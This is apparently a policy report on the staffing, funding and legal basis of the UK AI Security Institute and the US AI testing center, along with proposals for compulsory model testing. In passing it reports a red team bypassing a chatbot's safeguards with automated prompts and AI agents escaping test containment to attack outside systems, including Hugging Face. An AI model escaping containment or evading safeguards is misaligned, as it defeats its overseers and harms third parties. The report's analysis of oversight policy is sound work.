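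Ordinary civil service hiring would have been too slow. AI companies normally take about a week from application to first day at work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). British law generally requires open competition for civil service jobs but lets the Commission, which regulates hiring, allow exceptions. In 2024 the institute asked for help, and the Commission let it fill certain types of job without seeking permission for each person. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioral interviews.

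These exceptions are for a fixed period. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 senior appointments at the institute between April and October 2025, including its heads of testing and alignment, all of them temporary and approved for 24 months. The first approvals will run out in about spring 2027, and the institute could lose a large part of its senior technical staff that year without any minister deciding to cut it. It may well be able to extend the appointments or hire the same people permanently, but they have to plan their careers without knowing whether it will.

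Pay is the other difficulty. Most technical staff earn between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the institute's advertisement *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. A 2025 advertisement on the job site Jobijoba split the top figure into a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The allowance lets the institute pay far more than the usual civil service rate, but the government pays pension contributions only on the base salary. At the top level, it contributes about £20,000 a year, compared with £42,000 if the whole salary counted.

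According to The New York Times, many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies, and some described their work as a "tour of duty". Someone who gives up $2 million a year for the institute's top technical salary, about $195,000, takes a pay cut of about 90%. People who accept that must care about something other than money, so the institute can probably keep recruiting them. But a tour of duty is temporary, and many will probably leave after a few years even if everything goes well.

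The institute's leadership changes fit this pattern. Ollie Ilott, a former director, moved up to run AI policy in the department, and in August 2026 he became head of a new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, ran the institute as interim director. By the end of November its directors were Henry de Zoete, who had advised Rishi Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell. Both signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

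The scientific leadership changed too. Leung stepped back from her full-time roles at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving was still chief scientist in mid-2026, but the November version of the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page lists him as "Former Chief Scientist" and Yarin Gal as a former research director. None of these departures seems to have followed a political dispute, and Leung and Ilott remained available to advise their successors.

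### Budgets and staff compared

| Measure | Date | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 2026 | $10 million | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| Staff | First half of 2026 | Perhaps 20 | About 200, over 100 of them technical |
| Testing completed | Spring 2026 | More than 40 evaluations | More than 30 models |

The figure for the British budget comes from the AI Security Institute's *About*. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, but the announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does not give the period the money covers. Spread over three years, it would raise the yearly budget by about 60%.

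The American staff figure is only an inference. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, wrote in February 2026 that the UK institute had "10x more staff and 10x more funding", in a statement collected in the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026). The group was arguing for a bill to strengthen the center, so it had a reason to make the gap look large. The Associated Press put the funding gap at about eight to one.

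The two bodies are much closer in number of tests than in budget. DSIT counted the models its institute had tested, whereas NIST counted evaluations, and one model can go through several. DSIT's figure also leaves out most of the institute's research, such as its work on alignment and on how chatbots change people's political opinions. Even so, NIST's center evidently did a lot of testing with perhaps 20 people. With so few staff, though, it may have only two or three people who understand any one subject.

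### What leaves with people and what stays

Some of a tester's skill is tacit, meaning that the tester can use it but can't fully write it down. The sociologist Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) followed laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. The successful laboratories had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

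Attacking an AI model's safeguards probably depends on similar experience. In spring 2026 the UK institute's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, The New York Times reported. The team uses a custom algorithm that sends a model thousands of automated prompts. If the people who wrote it left, the institute would keep the algorithm but lose their sense of which attack to try next and of when a refusal shows that the model really can't do something.

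Security clearances also belong to individuals. The institute's usual clearance generally requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level requires ten. A researcher who moves from California to replace a departing chemical weapons specialist may therefore be unable to read the specialist's most important files.

Developers' trust also depends partly on who the testers are. A new tester is covered by the access agreement but lacks the working relationship that Anthropic's engineers built with government testers in 2025. Because sharing is voluntary, how much the new tester sees may depend on whether the engineers trust them.

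The things that stay are easier to list:

- **Test suites.** The body keeps its questions, simulated networks and scoring rules.
- **Software.** The UK institute's testing platform, Inspect, is open source, so anyone can use and change it.
- **Written procedures.** After the July 2026 hacking incident, for example, the institute changed its rules on internet access and containment.
- **Signed agreements.** These are with the government, so they continue when an official resigns.

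Inspect is the most durable of these. A tester gives it a set of tasks, chooses how the model will attempt them and specifies how to score the answers. The tester might, for example, give the model a command line and several tries. Inspect then runs the test and records each step so that others can repeat it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States. If ministers closed the UK institute, those users could carry on, although one of them would have to take over maintaining the code.

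Test suites go out of date much faster. Mythos doubled its success rate on the institute's simulated 32-step attack within about a month in spring 2026. A test that every leading model passes can no longer distinguish between them. A body that lost its specialists would still have usable tests for some months, but would then need people who could design harder ones. The short life of these tests supports Cavanaugh and Camilleri's description of the institute's technical staff as its "most critical asset".

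Agreements with developers are durable in law, but they are worth little if the evaluation body has no staff who know how to test what the developers send. In May 2026 the US center removed the details of its three newest agreements from its website without a public explanation, as Quartz reported. The removal did not cancel them.

### Elections and senior civil servants

Changes of president drive out experienced American officials, mainly those near the top. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2021) used personnel records covering millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. It found that senior career officials became more likely to leave after presidential elections, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. It also found some evidence that less senior executives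 stayed longer, perhaps because they hoped for the newly vacant jobs.

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) is more reassuring about the wider civil service. The study matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and found large partisan swings among political appointees but none among civil servants as a whole. But when the president was from the other party, officials who oversaw government contracts had cost overruns on their projects about 8% larger than average.

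The two studies are compatible, because a rise in departures among a few thousand senior people would barely change the overall rate for more than a million civil servants. The first study is the better guide to the US center, whose specialists are senior, unusually employable and close to a politically disputed subject. An 8% change in cost overruns is also modest, and managing contracts is very different from testing AI models.

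An increase in departures is more dangerous for a small team, which can lose a whole field of expertise even when its overall turnover looks tolerable. As a hypothetical example, suppose only two people at the center understand biological weapons, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the center has a 1% chance of losing both. Doubling each person's chance of leaving to 20% raises that to 4%. The real risk is probably higher, because the same layoff rumor or hostile director would make both more likely to leave.

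### How much of the loss a statute would have prevented

A statute that only guaranteed the US center's existence would probably have prevented very little of the staff turnover, because it would not have required the center to keep any particular scientist. NIST already had a statute when it faced the threat of layoffs in 2025. The Minority Business Development Agency had one too, and it lost most of its staff in spring 2025.

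A basic statute would not have kept Burns in the job either, because presidents can replace the heads of many statutory agencies at will, including NIST's director. Congress could have protected the center's director from dismissal without good cause, but such protection works slowly, as the Voice of America case showed. The center changed leaders twice more within about three months of Burns's removal.

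A carefully written statute could have done more to limit the planned transfers to the White House than any of the other losses. Federal law generally allows departments to lend staff to other parts of the government, so placing the center inside NIST by statute would not be enough. Congress would also have to specify who supervises the center's work, and perhaps restrict such loans. Even then, a president's advisers could call the center's officials and ask what they had found.

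A statute would not remove the difference in pay. Parliament could make the UK institute a separate body outside the civil service, which would probably make it easier to offer permanent jobs and higher salaries. But the Treasury would still influence the highest salaries, and no government is likely to match a multimillion-dollar offer. The institute's record suggests that money and political backing matter more than legal form. It recruited most of its technical staff while it had neither a statute nor a firm promise of one, and it lost several leaders in a year when ministers were offering it more money.

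A secure legal basis could still help attract people who would otherwise never apply, and who therefore don't appear in turnover figures. A researcher may hesitate to leave a well-paid job for a body that might not exist in three years. This effect is probably larger in the United States, where candidates saw the center come close to mass layoffs in 2025 and lose a new director within days in 2026. But a statute would reduce the risk of closure much more than the risk that the White House suddenly replaces the director.

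## What developers, governments and critics propose

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to write the US center into statute without giving it any power over developers. In July the British AI minister defended a testing system that has no statutory basis. The same month, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group, called for a regulator that could demand access to models. Each proposal would strengthen only part of the testing bodies' legal basis.

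| Proposal | Existence | Money | Power to compel | Protection of shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codify the body but keep testing voluntary | Stronger, in some bills only for a few years | A higher ceiling, but no guarantee | None | Stronger |
| Keep testing voluntary without a statute | Unchanged | Unchanged | None | Unchanged, except for what each agreement adds |
| Compel developers to submit to testing | Unchanged unless the same law covers it | Unchanged unless the same law covers it | Strong, for whatever the law lists | Possibly weaker, since officials could act on what they learn |

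Most people making these proposals have something to gain from them. A developer would prefer a tester that can't penalize it, and a minister would rather praise a system than admit it needs replacing. The details of their proposals are therefore better evidence of what worries them than the reasons they give in public.

### Three bills for the US center

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors two of the three main bills, both in the House. The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) deals only with the center. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft he produced with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would also regulate developers and override some state laws. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, lead the group behind the third bill, the Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*.

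| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Required within NIST; expires after five years | Required within Commerce; expires after three years | Required within NIST; no expiry date |
| Money | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum |
| Director | Chosen by the Secretary of Commerce; no fixed term | Chosen by the Secretary of Commerce; no fixed term | No rules for a separate director; NIST's director has the duties |
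| Access to models | Voluntary agreements, including for classified tests | Voluntary for the center; private auditors check developers | Voluntary |
| Confidentiality | No release without consent; no use in regulation | No release without consent; no use in regulation | Only the center may see what a company marks confidential |
| Status | Approved by committee in June 2026 | Discussion draft; parts became a separate bill in July | Introduced in February 2026 |

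None of them is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month, PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, still listed the Senate bill as only introduced. If Congress does not pass these bills before its term ends on January 3, 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

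The sums in the table are authorizations, which set out what Congress may spend. Congress provides the money in a separate appropriation, which can be less than the authorized amount or nothing. It can also fund a body it has never authorized. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. Codification could therefore leave the center's budget unchanged.

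Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts whom the center could hire outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. Even 15 such hires would be a large change for a center with perhaps 20 staff.

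The fees in the Great American draft would be a more dependable source of money. The center could charge auditors and the largest developers for its costs and spend the proceeds without waiting for an appropriation. James and colleagues found that British agencies that relied less on government appropriations were somewhat safer. A tester funded by the companies it tests might be tempted to please them, but the draft would require the center to set the fees by a public rule and collect no more than its costs.

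Because the five-year bill and the three-year draft would both expire, they give developers less assurance that the center will last. In the worked example, setting up deep access cost 3 and each later year was worth 1. Five guaranteed years are worth 3.7 today and three are worth 2.4, so the five-year guarantee would be enough to justify the cost, but the three-year guarantee would not. The guarantee also shrinks as the law nears expiry. A developer that first considered deep access four years into the five-year law would have one guaranteed year left, worth 0.9. Uncertainty about renewal would again mostly affect newcomers, as Michael Daniel thought it had in cybersecurity. Expiry would not close the center, since the Commerce Department could keep running it on its own authority, as it does now.

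None of the three bills would protect the center's director from dismissal. The two House texts would require the White House to include the director whenever it brings agencies together on AI policy, and would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. If either had been law in June 2026, the White House would have had to include the director in any interagency talks about Trump's testing order, but the president could still have put the NSA in charge.

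### What the confidentiality clauses would change

The confidentiality clauses may matter more to a developer with valuable secrets than the center's permanence. Both House texts exempt what a developer provides from freedom of information requests and forbid the government to publish it without the developer's consent. A similar express guarantee gave Monsanto a possible claim to compensation, but no AI developer has such a guarantee today.

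Both texts would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information to regulate the developer's related activities. This would partly close the gap that the Trade Secrets Act leaves, because it would apply to other officials as well as to the press and competitors. With such a rule in place, the Commerce Department would have had trouble relying on the center's own test results to impose export controls on Anthropic.

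The clause does not stop intelligence agencies from reading the results or prosecutors from using them in a criminal case. It also would not cover facts that officials learned elsewhere, such as from Amazon's report of the jailbreak. When a witness testifies under immunity, courts make prosecutors show that their evidence came from another source. The House texts set no such rule, so a developer and a regulator could argue for years about where the regulator learned a fact.

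A developer might also abuse the center's protection by handing over evidence of a dangerous ability so that no regulator could use it against the developer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act has a similar restriction, but it mostly protects routine technical data about attacks by outsiders. The center's protection could cover information about a danger that the developer itself created.

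Under the bill from Senators Young and Cantwell, by contrast, only the company and the center could see material that the company had marked confidential. This limit is tighter, but it fits poorly with current testing, which involves experts from other agencies. A developer that wanted those experts' help might have to leave the relevant material unmarked and so give up the protection.

The confidentiality clauses in the House texts would expire along with the rest of the section, and neither text preserves the protection for information that developers have already shared. If a developer gave the center its safeguard designs in the fourth year, only the general laws might protect them a year later. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps the protection in force after the section expires. A developer's lawyers would probably want that sentence more than a few extra years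 for the center.

The Great American draft would also give the center duties that might make developers more guarded. The center would license private auditors, read their reports and refer suspected violations to the Attorney General, who could seek up to $1 million for each day that a developer broke the transparency rules. A developer would then be volunteering its models to an office that could refer it for penalties. Aviation's reporting scheme avoided this problem by having NASA instead of the regulator collect the reports.

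### Support for a codified, voluntary center

OpenAI wants the center to become the government's main body for evaluating advanced models and tracking how far AI systems can improve themselves, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the company's June blueprint for federal law. Anthropic says it has argued for "well-funded teams" inside NIST and wants sustained investment in evaluators.

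Trade and advocacy groups gave similar reasons for supporting the Senate bill. In statements that Senator Young's office collected, the Software & Information Industry Association said the bill would give the center "needed authorities", and the Center for Data Innovation praised its voluntary standards. SeedAI, a nonprofit, came closest to arguing for permanence. It called the foundation of American AI leadership "institutional, not just industrial" and expected the links between government and industry to bring benefits over decades.

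None of the five groups in that collection said that developers hold anything back because the center might close. Supporters of codification would have had a strong motive to mention this if it were common, since it would be one of the best arguments for their bill. The omission is only weak evidence, because a company is unlikely to announce that it withholds things from the government, but it suggests that fear of closure is not the industry's main concern.

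Codification still has much in its favor. It would place no burden on developers, and Republicans and Democrats already agree on it. It would also give employees and developers a law to cite in court if a later administration tried to close the center. Voice of America's staff had such a law, but the center's staff do not. The sponsors have also adapted to the current administration. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, presents the new version as reflecting Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's rebranding of the center.

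The obvious weakness is that a developer could still legally send the center a model on the morning of its release, or not send it at all. Congress might also treat the subject as settled once it had passed a law, which would make a stronger one less likely for several years.

Supporters can reply that the center needs staff and reliable tests before it makes sense to require developers to undergo its evaluations. The Institute for Security and Technology made a related criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, arguing that it presents its obligations as a list when some must come before others. The AI Security and Innovation Act leaves room for this approach by inviting the Secretary of Commerce to study whether the center should have more authority or become a separate agency. But the study is optional, and a Secretary who liked the existing arrangement would have no reason to begin it.

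### Britain's delayed bill and the defense of voluntary testing

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the UK institute into an arm's-length body. The bill would have changed both the institute's status and its powers.

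The bill never appeared. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the new Trump administration. By that summer Kyle was planning a broader bill that also covered copyright, which added at least another year to the delay. In August 2026 eWeek reported that the government still had not committed to compulsory testing.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, but he also pointed to the early access that the leading developers were already giving the institute. A law requiring that access would seem to add little and might bring lawyers into a relationship that engineers were managing well.

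A compulsory system would also be hard to define. eWeek pointed out that a law would have to settle whether testers examine only the underlying model or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. The choice matters, since the institute's July incident could not have happened without Mythos 5's internet access. Under a voluntary arrangement, the testers and the developer can agree on the scope of each test and change it quickly.

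The White House's request in September weakened the argument that access was already secure. The access Narayan had described depended on companies' consent, and those companies had to consider Washington's wishes.

His defenders can fairly answer that a British statute could not have overridden an American export control. But a statute would help with problems that developers cause. The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was largely about what counts as a release. A statute could define release as the day the public can first use a model and set a deadline before that day. No American official caused that dispute, so British law could probably have prevented it.

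Keeping the present system would leave the institute's existence, funding and powers as legally insecure as they are now. The government could strengthen confidentiality without Parliament by writing stricter terms into its agreements with developers, since British courts enforce contracts. It could also publish what those agreements require, which would place little burden on developers and would let outsiders judge whether voluntary testing works as well as ministers say.

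### Arguments that American law already suffices

The Trump administration has built its testing system under NIST's existing statutes, without asking Congress to codify the center or give it power over developers. When Obernolte asked about the center in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" and explained that the government struggles to recruit people who could earn much more in industry. More money would help with recruitment, and Congress can provide it without codifying the center.

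The best argument for this approach is its flexibility. Trump signed his testing order about eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Congress rarely moves that fast. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Amodei was arguing for legislation, but an opponent could use the same comparison to warn that a law written for today's models would soon be out of date.

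The administration's actions have also shown the drawbacks of this flexibility for developers and the public. In 2026 officials paused the center's publications, removed a new director within days and planned to move three of its leaders to the White House, all without breaking a law. A developer that trusts the current officials may not mind, but one planning several years ahead has to guess who will be in charge and what they will want to know.

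The White House supports some AI legislation. According to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), Trump has urged Congress to pass a law that would override state rules on AI. If developers cooperate with the center partly to show that states need not regulate them, such a law could reduce their cooperation by removing that pressure, even if it did not change the center itself.

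### A regulator that could demand access

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants Britain to create a dedicated AI regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it finds harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarizes its reasoning. The UK institute has excellent technical staff, but it relies on companies' goodwill and has no link to anyone who can act on its findings. If it found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, it could warn the developer and ministers, but no official would have clear power to stop the release.

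This argument is strong because it holds even if developers cooperate. With perfect access, the institute could still only advise. As in the worked example, a large enough penalty would also make up for a short expected life.

The main danger is that developers would become less frank. Anthropic listed its safeguards' weaknesses for testers who could not punish it, and it might not do so for a regulator that could delay a product. Parliament could reduce this risk by keeping the institute separate from the new regulator and limiting the information they share. But each limit would make it harder for the regulator to act on dangers the institute finds. A workable compromise might let the institute keep ordinary weaknesses confidential but require it to report any danger on a short list of severe ones.

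### Anthropic's changing proposals

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in asking for compulsory testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Trump's order should be strengthened to require tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology compared the company's framework to aviation regulation, because the government could block or reverse a release that failed the tests. OpenAI's proposal would not let the evaluator block releases.

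The bill Anthropic then circulated in Congress was considerably milder. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explained that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

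Private evaluators would do the testing. They would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers they examined could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the department. Hashim noted that evaluators could certify themselves and quoted the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

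An experiment in India gives Bullock's worry some support. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), studied factories in Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Anthropic's draft would forbid payment that depended on the result, but an auditor would still know that it could lose next year's contract over a negative report.

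Critics also objected that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft. Anthropic had said that the bill represented its June framework, but that framework (Anthropic, 2026) included licensing evaluators among the federal government's functions, and the October draft omitted this licensing. Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on companies' security and on containment failures.

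Anthropic did not write the draft for the public, so it is useful evidence of what a leading developer wants from a statute. Its most striking protection is that a judge must approve any order to block a model. Four months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had taken the company's best models off the market with only a letter. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than weak enforcement against everyone. His conclusion may be unkind, but it suggests that the company worries more about what officials can do with a finding than about whether the center survives.

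In November Amodei asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, evaluators working inside developers' offices, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Resident evaluators would have deeper access than either government body is known to have had, since they could observe a model during development instead of receiving it shortly before launch.

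David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His objection is reasonable in principle, because a large company can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small one. But the plan covers frontier developers, which are mostly rich, and a power to block training would hurt a leading company at least as much as its rivals. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the October draft, which seemed designed to keep officials from blocking anything without going to a judge. A legislator who wanted to know Anthropic's position could usefully ask which of the two it would support in a vote.

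### Who would hold the power in the American bills

The American proposals to compel developers mostly rely on private auditors, so the center itself would still need a developer's consent to test a model. This is true of the Anthropic draft and largely true of the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and colleagues introduced in July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American draft. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that grow with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

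Mandatory private audits could make developers cooperate with the center either less or more. Developers might see the center as an unnecessary second examiner and share less with it. Or they might use its specialists to prepare for the audit, especially on weapons, where few private auditors have access to secret information. Congress could resolve this by requiring auditors to consult the center on weapons.

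Accidents over the summer added to the pressure for such a law. In July an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the bill and have a committee take it up in September.

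Experience in the states suggests that any federal law will be modest. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills on advanced AI had failed, while milder ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. A federal law of the milder type would make current practice the legal minimum. It would most affect a developer that now cooperates less than its competitors, and would change little for Anthropic or OpenAI.

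### What the EU's powers have produced so far

The European Union already has the power that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants for Britain. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model through a technical interface or ask for its source code, but it does not require developers to get approval before a release.

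The EU's AI Office has a weaker legal basis than its powers suggest. The Commission created it within one of its own departments by a decision in January 2024, before the AI Act became law. The Act refers to the Office but gives the enforcement powers to the Commission. A future Commission could therefore rename or reorganize the Office, much as Lutnick renamed the US center, without changing developers' obligations or the fines they face. Developers therefore have little reason to care how long the Office lasts.

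The prospect of enforcement led some companies to cooperate before the powers took effect. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Under the code, they give the Office a safety report on each of their most powerful models. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. This fits the theory that companies cooperate when enforcement is near, although signatories were also promised simpler dealings with the regulator.

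The Commission's powers have produced few public results so far. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* relayed a report that by mid-October the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other systems. On December 4, the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg story. There seems to be no public case yet in which the Commission has forced a developer to open a model to its testers.

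The UK institute published far more than the Commission did, despite having no legal powers. The comparison favors the institute, though, because the July incident it described happened in its own test and it already had the records. The Commission had held its powers for only four months, and a regulator has to follow procedures that a research body can skip.

The AI Act may also limit what the Commission can do. It exempts some research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission's power to compel cooperation would be weakest before release, when the two voluntary bodies do their most useful work.
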